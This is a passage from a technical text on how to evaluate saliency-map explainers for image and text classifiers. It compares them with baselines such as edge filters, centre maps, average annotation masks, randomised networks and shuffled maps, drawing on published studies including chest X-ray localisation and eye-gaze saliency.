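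The obvious objection is that the network may really rely on edges, in which case a good map *should* look like an edge map. An analysis in the same paper supports this objection. Take a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

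where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result survives and 0 where it becomes zero. In an evenly coloured region, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the score changes. The map therefore traces the edges, yet it is the exact gradient of the network.

So resemblance to an edge map alone can't show that a saliency map is empty, nor that it is informative, since networks of this kind with quite different filters would all tend to produce edge-like maps. A more useful test is to compare both maps' deletion scores on more than one network. If the first network relies on edges, the edge map will do well, and an explainer that only matches it may still be faithful. If a second network relies on colour, the edge map should do worse there, and a good explainer should beat it. An explainer that matches the edge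 map on the first network and whose score drops just as much on the second is probably only detecting edges.

### An edge filter in the remove-and-retrain test

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a Sobel filter and random scores the same way as the explainers. Their test, remove-and-retrain, adds retraining to a deletion test. They used an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch for each setting on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy meant that the explainer had been better at finding the useful pixels.

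The original network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were removed. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the damaged pictures were unlike those the original network was trained on, since they still contained most of the information needed for classification.

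Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores at every level of removal on all three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs of birds). They did no better than the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad also did worse than random scores. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than both baselines. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

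Squaring the scores of the three basic explainers, without averaging, raised their performance slightly above random. Squaring can't change the order of scores that are all positive, so the original rankings must have been worse because of how they handled negative values. The explainers' poor results may therefore be partly due to how the researchers turned gradients into a ranking, and not to the gradients themselves.

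The results also show that a more structured baseline isn't always harder to beat. The basic explainers performed worse than random scores throughout but sometimes matched the Sobel filter, so in those cases the filter must also have performed worse than random. Using the Sobel filter as the only baseline would have made the test too lenient.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad should also have been compared with a salient-object map and a blurred edge map. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two explainers seemed to remove whole objects, as a salient-object map would, while the others removed scattered pixels. Smoothness may also have helped the two explainers. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same test on small photographs and found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of its own explainer, until smoothing the latter's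 maps brought the two level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in this test. Hooker and colleagues also used a single architecture from the 2010s, so their ranking may not hold for current models.

### Whether people do better with the real map

Studies with human users can use the same kind of control. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay users, 161 for a task with ImageNet pictures and 159 for a harder one with dog breeds. Each user saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some users saw only this, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), a salient-object map, or three similar training pictures with that label. The table shows the users' mean accuracy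 in per cent.

| Shown to the user | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| + Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| + extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| + salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| + three similar pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. However, each group had just over 30 users, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The 0.5-point gap between Grad-CAM and the salient-object map therefore has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real advantage of 4 points for Grad-CAM would be compatible with these data. On dog breeds, users of extremal perturbation did significantly worse than users of the salient-object map.

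Users can also behave differently even when their average accuracy is similar. On unmanipulated dog pictures, Grad-CAM users were right 77.85% of the time when the classifier was right and 39.47% when it was wrong. For users of the salient-object map, the figures were 71.17% and 46.18%. Grad-CAM users accepted the classifier's label more often, which made them 6.7 points more accurate when it was correct and 6.7 points less accurate when it was wrong, and these differences cancel in the average.

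Real maps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The 1,150 participants saw a few pictures with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without maps. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier. The scores below are relative to the group without maps, whose score is 1.

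| Task | Model-independent map | Range of six explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox (ImageNet) | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

All six explainers beat the model-independent map on the first two tasks, with Grad-CAM at 1.34 on huskies and wolves. On the foxes, three of the six did worse than the map. Colin and colleagues report significance tests that compare explainers with the group that saw no maps. With about 30 people per group, a lead of 1.05 over 1.02 is therefore weak evidence, but Grad-CAM's lead of 0.39 on the first task is hard to dismiss.

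Even this lead may slightly overstate how much Grad-CAM helps. The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, while a map of what stands out probably marks the animal. The control map would then have pointed people to the wrong place, and people who saw it did score lower than people who saw no map. Grad-CAM's lead over no map is 0.34.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from their tasks. Anyone who can recognise the object in the picture can judge a label without knowing where the classifier found its evidence. In the husky task, people had to discover where that evidence was. The foxes are harder, because a map that marks the ears doesn't show what about the ears mattered.

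Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found that whether saliency maps appear to help depends heavily on the control. People with saliency maps usually beat random guessing, though no study found this in every condition. Results were mixed when saliency maps were compared with model-independent maps or confidence scores, and people with saliency maps were usually no more accurate than the classifier alone.

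The ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of control can matter within a single study. They reweighted their results for unmanipulated pictures to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full dataset. A rule that accepted a label if the classifier's confidence was high enough was right 80.79% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and users with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. Heatmaps thus seem to add up to 8 points over the classifier alone, and up to 4 over users who saw only the confidence. But the salient-object map was one of these heatmaps, and the accuracies for all three kinds were within about 2 points of one another.

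## Baselines computed from a dataset

A baseline can use what the images in a dataset have in common, which an edge filter can't do because it processes one image at a time. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, and chest X-rays show the lungs in roughly the same place in every patient. A researcher can turn such regularities into a fixed map that is used for every test image and every model. On two sets of chest X-rays, a fixed map matched or beat seven of eight common explainers at locating disease.

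### Centre maps and average masks

A centre map gives the middle of the image the highest score and lets the scores fall off towards the edges, usually as a Gaussian:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\nu\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, $\sigma$ sets the width of the bump, and $\nu$ is the ratio of its vertical variance to its horizontal variance. The bump is round if $\nu$ is 1.

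The researcher chooses $\sigma$ and $\nu$ on held-out data, that is, annotated images excluded from the final test. One way is to try a range of values, score each resulting map with the metric used to evaluate the explainers, and keep the values that score best.

The width $\sigma$ makes no difference to many tests, including deletion tests and PxAP, because they use only the order of the scores. Widening the bump raises every score outside the exact centre but never changes their order. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets $\sigma$ to 1. The width does matter for metrics that use the size of the scores, such as the share of a map's total score that falls on the object. The ratio $\nu$ affects both the order and the size of the scores, so it is worth fitting for either kind of metric.

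An average mask drops the assumption that the centre is special. It is the mean of all the annotated regions in the training data, after rescaling them to a common size:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j(p)$$

$M_j(p)$ is 1 if pixel $p$ lies in the annotated region of training image $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score $A(p)$ is therefore the share of training images whose region includes that pixel. With three training images on a grid of 4 by 4 cells, the average might be

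$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&2&1\\0&2&3&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cell in the third row and third column belongs to all three regions and scores 1. Two of its neighbours score 0.67, and five other cells score 0.33.

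With enough training images, no other fixed map has a higher expected precision than the average mask. If a map marks $k$ cells, the expected number that lie on the object is the sum of those cells' probabilities of belonging to it. The best map therefore marks the $k$ cells with the highest probabilities, and the average mask estimates these probabilities. In the earlier example of a 4 by 4 object that is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10 by 10 grid, the top 16 cells of the average mask would form the central square, which has an expected precision of 0.33. If the objects in a dataset tend to be at the bottom left, the average mask will peak there instead.

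With only a few training regions, the average mask is patchy, so a Gaussian with two fitted parameters is safer. A researcher can also average the regions separately for each class, such as dogs and cars. But if the researcher uses the model's prediction to choose which average to apply, the baseline depends partly on the model.

### Keeping the test data out

Suppose a test image's region covers the bottom right 2 by 2 cells of the 4 by 4 grid. One of the three highest-scoring cells of the average mask is in this region, for a precision of 0.33. If the researcher had included the test image's own region in the average, the cell in the third row and third column would still rank first, but four cells would tie for second, two of them in the test region. With ties broken at random, two of the top three cells would be correct on average, for a precision of 0.67. The baseline's score doubles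 because the average includes the region it is tested on.

One extra region hardly matters among thousands of training regions, but it can matter a lot in a small dataset, such as one for a rare disease. The error always favours the baseline, so it could make a useful explainer look worthless.

If there are no annotated images to spare, the researcher can build a separate average for each test image from all the *other* images:

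$$A_{-i}(p) = \frac{nA(p) - M_i(p)}{n-1}$$

With medical images, the average should also exclude other images of the same patient, since two X-rays taken a week apart may show the same diseased area.

The same rule applies to the explainer. If its developers choose the amount of smoothing that scores best on the test images, the explainer gets the unfair advantage instead.

### The centre bias in human gaze

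Researchers who study eye movements have used centre maps for years. Their saliency models predict where people will look in a picture, and they compare the predictions with fixations, the points where viewers' eyes came to rest. Tatler's *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) described a strong tendency to look at the centre that is largely independent of what the picture shows, so a model can predict many fixations just by favouring the centre. *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2011) compared 30 models on three datasets and found that a plain centred Gaussian blob did better than many of them.

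Whether a saliency model beats a centre map can depend on how well the researcher fits the map. Clarke and Tatler (2014), in *Deriving an appropriate baseline for describing fixation behaviour*, discuss a 2012 comparison in which only two models beat a centre map, by 0.018 and 0.028 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That map's shape was based on the picture's aspect ratio. Clarke and Tatler fitted the shape to the fixations instead, which raised the centre map's score by an average of 0.014 across ten datasets. If the 2012 map gained as much, the smaller lead would shrink to 0.004.

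On average, their best fit had a $\sigma^2$ of 0.22, with distances measured in half-widths of the picture, and a $\nu$ of 0.45. In a picture with sides in the ratio 4:3, the standard deviation is then 23% of the width and 21% of the height. Because $\nu$ is a ratio of variances, it should be compared with the square of the aspect ratio, which is 0.75 squared, or 0.56. Clarke and Tatler stress that $\nu$ is well below 0.75 itself, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The average values of $\sigma^2$ and $\nu$ worked almost as well as a separate fit for each dataset. For viewers who had seen fewer than about 15 pictures, they worked better than a separate fit for each viewer.

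### Information gain

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, built the comparison into the score itself. They treated each model's map as a probability distribution over the picture and measured how much better it predicted the fixations than a map that ignores the picture. This measure is called information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_{\text{model}}(x_i \mid I_i) - \log_2 p_{\text{centre}}(x_i)\right]$$

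Here $N$ is the number of fixations, $x_i$ is the location of fixation $i$ and $I_i$ is the picture in which it occurred. Suppose a viewer looks at a cell to which the centre map gives a probability of 0.02 and the model gives 0.08. The gain for that fixation is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If the next fixation lands where the centre map gives 0.04 and the model gives 0.02, the model loses 1 bit. Its information gain over the two fixations averages 0.5 bits per fixation. A model that reproduces the centre map has an information gain of 0, whatever its raw score.

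Kümmerer and colleagues made a centre map for each picture from a histogram of the fixations on all other pictures, which makes it the gaze equivalent of an average mask. On 463 photographs, the centre map beat a uniform map by 0.89 bits. The best saliency model at the time beat the uniform map by 1.29 bits, and predicting each viewer's fixations from those of other viewers beat it by 2.1 bits. The best model thus captured 62% of what was predictable beyond the uniform map, but only 34% of what was predictable beyond the centre map. Many other models did worse than the centre map unless the researchers added a centre component to them.

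*Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics* (2015), by the same team, explains why different metrics had ranked models differently. Some metrics reward a model for including the centre bias, while others penalise it. Localisation tests for explainers also reward centre bias, because a map gets full credit for marking the centre whenever the object is there.

A model can have nearly the same raw score on two datasets but very different information gain. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, tested a model called UNISAL on several eye-tracking datasets. On two of them, its raw scores were 0.865 and 0.873, on the scale where 0.5 is chance, but its information gain was 0.10 bits on the first and 0.71 bits on the second. Part of this difference may come from poorly calibrated probabilities, which don't affect the raw scores because those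 use only the order of the map's values.

The best gaze models now easily outperform the centre map. On five datasets, the 2025 model gained an average of 1.03 bits over the centre map, slightly more than the 1.00 bits gained by predicting from other viewers' fixations. The second figure is used as an estimate of the most a model can gain. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) points out that a model can't really exceed this limit, so the estimate must be too low. The paper's improved estimate still includes a centre map as one component.

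Information gain can be applied to an explainer by using the pixels of the annotated region in place of fixations, and the average mask can replace the centre map. Explainers don't produce probabilities, so their scores must first be converted. One can set negative scores to zero, add a small constant to each score and divide by the total. Without the constant, a single score of zero inside the region would make the result minus infinity. The size of the constant and any rescaling of the scores affect the result, so the researcher should choose them on held-out images.

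### A centre map and equal tuning for object localisation

A centre map also helped correct an overestimate of progress in computer vision. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network learns to find objects from labels such as "duck", which don't give the object's location. The standard method was class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Papers on later methods reported large improvements. On a dataset of bird photographs, for example, the reported share of images in which a method both classified and located the bird correctly rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

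Choe and colleagues suspected that the improvements came from tuning. A method needs a threshold to turn its map into a box around the object. Developers had chosen thresholds and other settings in different ways, some by looking at test results. So Choe and colleagues tried 30 random settings for CAM and each of five later methods on every network and dataset, and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. To take thresholds out of the comparison, they scored boxes at each method's best threshold and used PxAP where outlines were available. They also scored a centre map and a network trained directly on the annotated images used for tuning.

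| Dataset | Centre map | CAM | Best later method | Trained on the annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Birds | 59.7 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 68.7 |

The figures are percentages averaged over three networks. The best later method varied by dataset, and the best overall beat CAM by only 0.2 points (64.0 against 63.8). In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the extended version with revised metrics, all five later methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM.

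CAM averages 63.8, while the centre map, a blob that ignores the picture, averages almost 53. (The paper gives the centre map's average as 52.3, but its three figures average 52.7.) On ImageNet, CAM covers 80% of the distance from the centre map to the network trained on annotations, but on birds it covers only 28%. Badly chosen settings could also score below the centre map, as about two thirds of the random settings did on the bird photographs.

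These methods change how the network is trained, so the experiment didn't compare explainers on a fixed network, but its lesson about tuning still applies to such comparisons. If a research team has used 1,000 annotated images to choose an explainer's smoothing and threshold, it should use those images for the baselines too. Some newer work treats such baselines as compulsory. *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, for instance, includes a centre map in every run.

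### Eight explainers on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used average masks in a medical setting. Published studies had used saliency maps to show where in a scan the disease was, and Arun and colleagues tested whether the maps were good enough for that. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in one dataset and pneumonia in another. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax, with the affected area outlined, and 601 with pneumonia, with the area marked by boxes.

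The eight explainers were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of the last two, and XRAI. XRAI starts from integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image, adding the regions that gain the most attribution first.

Arun and colleagues scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, the same kind of summary as PxAP. They computed the average mask from the annotations in the training and validation sets, not the test set. For a more demanding comparison, they trained networks specifically to locate the disease, a U-Net for the pneumothorax outlines and a RetinaNet for the pneumonia boxes.

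| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst explainer (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best explainer (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only explainer to beat the average mask, and it did so on both datasets. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and their combination did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the other four explainers were significantly worse. For pneumonia, all seven explainers other than XRAI scored below the average mask.

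Without this baseline, an explainer that scored 0.45 on pneumonia would look twice as good as the best pneumothorax map, even though it would be less accurate than the average mask, a fixed picture of where pneumonia usually occurs. The average mask accounts for differences in the size of the annotated areas, as a random baseline does, and also for their position.

XRAI's mean score is clearly but modestly higher than the average mask's. It closes 31% of the gap between the average mask and the U-Net for pneumothorax, and 41% of the gap between the average mask and the RetinaNet for pneumonia. Its pneumothorax score also varies widely between patients, with a standard deviation across images (0.240) larger than its mean (0.224), so a doctor could not rely on the map for any particular X-ray. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation if localisation is the goal.

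These results are from 2020, for convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, so they are weak evidence of how explainers perform on current medical models. The baseline is still useful. For example, Han and Kim's 2026 heart ultrasound study used random maps to set its chance level. An average of the experts' outlines would probably be much harder to beat, because the standard views of the heart put the left ventricle in much the same place in every video.

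### Annotations the explainer never saw

A developer might call this comparison unfair, because the average mask is computed from thousands of expert annotations and an explainer typically uses none. Whether the objection is justified depends on what the developer claims about the explainer.

Comparing a saliency map with an average mask is fair if the claim is that the map shows a doctor where the disease is. The doctor doesn't care how the map was made, and a hospital with annotated X-rays can average the annotations in seconds. Anyone who runs a localisation test needs some annotations anyway. The objection that an average mask requires annotations is stronger for a new disease that nobody has annotated. No average mask would be available, so a centre map, or an average mask from a similar disease, would be a fairer baseline.

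Scoring below the average mask is not evidence that a map is unfaithful, because the network may rely on something outside the annotated area, like the classifier that recognised cars partly by the road. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which can reveal pneumothorax because doctors use it to treat the condition. Scoring above the average mask is not evidence of faithfulness either. XRAI was the only explainer to do so, yet its maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

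An explainer that scores lower than the average mask may still add information about location. For example, suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 cells, with 20 cells for each lung and a diseased area of 8 cells in the left one. The average mask marks both lungs, since the disease is equally common on either side, and has a precision of 8/40, or 0.20. The explainer marks the whole half of the image that contains the diseased lung, for a precision of 8/50, or 0.16, but it identifies the correct side, which the average mask can't do. Keeping only the cells marked by both maps leaves the 20 cells of the left lung, which raises precision to 0.40 and still covers the whole diseased area.

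A combination of the two maps, such as their product, is therefore also worth scoring. If the product scores higher than the average mask alone on test images, the explainer's map contains information about the individual X-ray that was not apparent from its own score.

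## Baselines computed from the model or the explainer

Edge maps and average masks reproduce regularities in photographs, but explainers also introduce regularities of their own. Grad-CAM produces blobs, plain gradients produce speckle, and some text explainers tend to give high scores to the first word. These patterns can raise an explainer's evaluation score even if they are unrelated to the prediction being explained. To build a baseline with the same patterns, a researcher can run the explainer with one input deliberately wrong, such as the network or the photograph, or rearrange the maps it has already produced.

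| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Map from a network with randomised weights | the photograph, the network's architecture and the explainer's calculation | what the network learned in training |
| Map for another input | the trained network and the usual shape, smoothness and position of the maps | any match with this photograph |
| Map for another class | the photograph and the trained network | evidence specific to the class being explained |
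| Average map over many inputs | the positions that the explainer favours with this network | everything specific to one input |
| The explainer's own map, shifted | the scores and the pattern they form | the position of the pattern |
| The explainer's own map, shuffled | the scores | their arrangement |

A map for another class is most useful as a baseline when the two classes depend on different evidence. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "cat" map should do worse than the "dog" map when a deletion test tracks the probability of "dog". Two similar breeds of dog may depend on the same fur, so similar maps would be correct. The baseline also fails for a network with only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the two gradient maps differ only in sign, and taking absolute values makes them identical.

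A shift has to be large enough that the shifted map overlaps little with the original. Moving a 4 by 4 blob one cell to the right leaves 12 of its 16 cells overlapping the original, so the shifted map would still get most of the original's score.

### Building the first two baselines

To make a map from a network with randomised weights:

1. Copy the trained network and replace the copy's weights. One can draw new starting weights or, as Wang and colleagues note, shuffle a layer's trained weights, which keeps the values but destroys their order.
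2. Run the explainer on the copy with the same photograph, class and settings.
3. Score the map in the same test as the real one. In a deletion test, the *trained* network must make the predictions for both maps.
4. Repeat with several random draws and average the scores, since a single draw may be lucky.

To make a map for another input:

1. Choose another test photograph at random. With medical images, it should come from another patient.
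2. Run the explainer on that photograph, using the trained network.
3. Lay the resulting map over the original photograph and score it there.
4. Repeat with many other photographs and average the scores.

Suppose an explainer always marks the object exactly, and the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the earlier 10 by 10 grid. The explainer's map for another photograph is then a randomly placed 4 by 4 square, with an expected precision of 0.22, compared with 1.0 for the real map. If all objects were centred, both maps would score 1.0, and the test could not show that the explainer had responded to the photograph.

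### How much maps change when the weights are random

Adebayo and colleagues made weight randomisation popular, though they measured the similarity between saliency maps from the trained and randomised networks and did not score the maps against each other. For cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until the whole network was random. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact.

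Their measures of similarity included Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. SSIM is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for maps with no structure in common.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially as the researchers randomised the weights, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on how the researchers treated negative scores. When they took absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original maps dropped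 to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

A linear model with three pixels shows how this can happen. The pixels have brightness 10, 1 and 0, and the trained weights are 0.5, −2 and 3. Input times gradient gives scores of 5, −2 and 0. Random weights of −0.8, 1 and −1 give −8, 1 and 0. The absolute scores are in the same order both times, because the brightest pixel gets the largest and the black pixel always gets zero. Their rank correlation is therefore 1. The signed scores are in reverse order, so their correlation is −1. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages zero.

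Sundararajan and Taly made this point in a 2018 reply to the study. They showed that integrated gradients passes the test if the signs are kept, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). The reply is convincing for maps shown with signs, but it doesn't help a user who sees an unsigned heatmap, which would look much the same for an untrained network.

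Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the true labels, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. This control requires a full training run, but the network's weights come from training, which may make it a more realistic baseline than a network with random weights.

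### X-rays on which a random network did better

Arun and colleagues ran the same localisation test on maps from their trained networks and from networks with random weights. For each of the eight explainers, the table shows which network's maps located the disease better.

| Result | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network better | plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM, XRAI | plain gradients, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, XRAI |
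| No significant difference | SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients | integrated gradients, guided backpropagation |
| Random network better | none | SmoothGrad, smoothed integrated gradients |

SmoothGrad therefore located pneumonia better when applied to a network that had learned nothing about pneumonia than when applied to the trained network. One possible reason is that a random convolutional network still responds to contrast, and pneumonia often appears as a pale patch. The trained network may also have relied on evidence outside the boxes that experts drew. Either way, the localisation scores do not support the claim that these maps show which parts of the image the network learned to use.

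Arun and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed when they randomised the network. To set a pass mark for each explainer, they took 50 random pairs of maps from different X-rays, all from the trained network, and calculated the mean SSIM. An explainer passed if the SSIM between its original maps and those from the fully randomised network fell below this mean, so randomising the network had to change a map more than switching to another patient's X-ray did on average.

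This rule is better than a fixed threshold because it accounts for how similar an explainer's maps generally are. Suppose one explainer's maps for different patients have a mean SSIM of 0.6, and randomising the weights lowers their similarity to the original maps to 0.5. This explainer passes because 0.5 is below 0.6. Another explainer produces noisy maps, with a mean SSIM of 0.1 between patients and 0.2 between maps made before and after randomisation. It fails, even though randomisation changed its maps more.

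Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed for both diseases. XRAI, the best at localisation, failed for both. Five of the eight explainers failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, plain gradients failed and guided backpropagation passed, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found. The pass mark may explain part of this reversal. Chest X-rays look alike, so an explainer that traces ribs and lungs will produce similar maps for different patients, which makes its own pass mark easy to meet.

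### Leaf photographs and partly randomised networks

A partly randomised network is a less clear-cut control. For example, in *FedXCrop*, Saini and colleagues (2026) trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves, and it reached over 99% accuracy. They then randomised the network in stages from the output down, and at each stage computed the rank correlation between the original maps and the new ones.

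| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| + last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| + next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| + next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| + next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that the structure of the image determines much of its map. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.81 show that the SmoothGrad maps depended little on the top layers, but the blocks below still had their trained weights, so the maps could reflect what those blocks had learned about leaves. With the whole network randomised, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.26, not far above Grad-CAM's 0.18. Grad-CAM can also be expected to react early, because it weights the last block's grids by gradients that come straight from the classifier.

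The study has no equivalent of the 50-pair pass mark. Its photographs show single leaves against a plain background, so maps for two different leaves might also have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3. The check covered only 40 photographs, all of apple leaves.

The result still matters for the study's localisation scores. SmoothGrad's highest point fell on diseased tissue in 61% to 64% of photographs, compared with 28% to 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. The researchers marked the diseased tissue automatically by its colour, and they note that diseased spots have strong contrast, which would attract an explainer driven by the image. Running the same pointing test on the fully randomised network would show how much of SmoothGrad's lead comes from contrast.

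### Shuffled maps in a study of brain recordings

Shuffling an explainer's map gives a baseline with the same scores in random places. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, used this baseline with networks that remove artefacts from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Artefacts are contamination from eye movements, muscles and motion. The explainer, SmoothGrad, scored each moment of a two-second recording for its effect on how much the network removed.

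The temporal artifact alignment score (TAAS) measures whether the map's high scores coincide with the artefact:

$$\mathrm{TAAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\tau} |P(\tau) - Q(\tau)|$$

Here, $\tau$ is a short stretch of time, $P(\tau)$ is the share of the map's total score in that stretch, and $Q(\tau)$ is the share of the artefact's energy in the same stretch. A score of 1 means $P$ and $Q$ match perfectly.

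| Artefact | Real map | Shuffled map | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movement | 0.544 | 0.439 | 19.3% |
| Muscle | 0.819 | 0.777 | 5.1% |
| Motion | 0.750 | 0.734 | 2.1% |

A TAAS of 0.82 for muscle artefacts is only slightly higher than the 0.78 a shuffled map gets. Shuffling spreads the scores evenly over time, so a shuffled map gets a high TAAS when the artefact's energy is also spread fairly evenly. For example, if four stretches contain 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the energy, a flat map has a TAAS of 0.90. If one stretch contains 70% and the others 10% each, the flat map gets only 0.55. Eye blinks are brief, which may be why shuffling made more difference for them.

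The same study also used a deletion score that subtracts the effect of removing random moments. Shuffling the maps lowered this score much more, by 85% to 95%. A large fall is expected, since the highest-scored moments of a shuffled map are random.

Lam and colleagues also replaced the trained network with an untrained one. The untrained network was far worse at cleaning recordings, but its combined score for explanation reliability was slightly higher, for example 0.64 instead of 0.57 for eye movements. They reply that this score measures how well the explanation describes the network's behaviour, and that useless behaviour can still have a good explanation. They are right, which is why step 3 of the procedure above requires the trained network. If each map is tested on the network that produced it, the baseline may score higher because it faithfully describes a random network.

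### The habits of text explainers

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that text explainers can prefer certain positions regardless of the words. An average map needs this stronger justification because such a preference seems odd. The researchers generated sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks), gave them random labels, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels. Since there was nothing to learn, the models performed at chance level on new sequences. The researchers then recorded which token each of six explainers scored highest in 1,000 test sequences, for ten training runs of each model.

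An unbiased explainer should select all 20 positions about equally often. The researchers measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of commas and full stops, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while LIME had distances of 0.23 and 0.07. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position. Some explainers also favoured certain tokens. For example, integrated gradients selected full stops more often than commas for ModernBERT.

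Two common faithfulness measures, one that removes the top token and one that keeps only that token, did not detect these preferences. On sequences of varied punctuation, both stayed within 0.07 of zero for all six explainers. These near-zero scores reflect that no token predicted the label, but they don't distinguish plain gradients from the less biased explainers.

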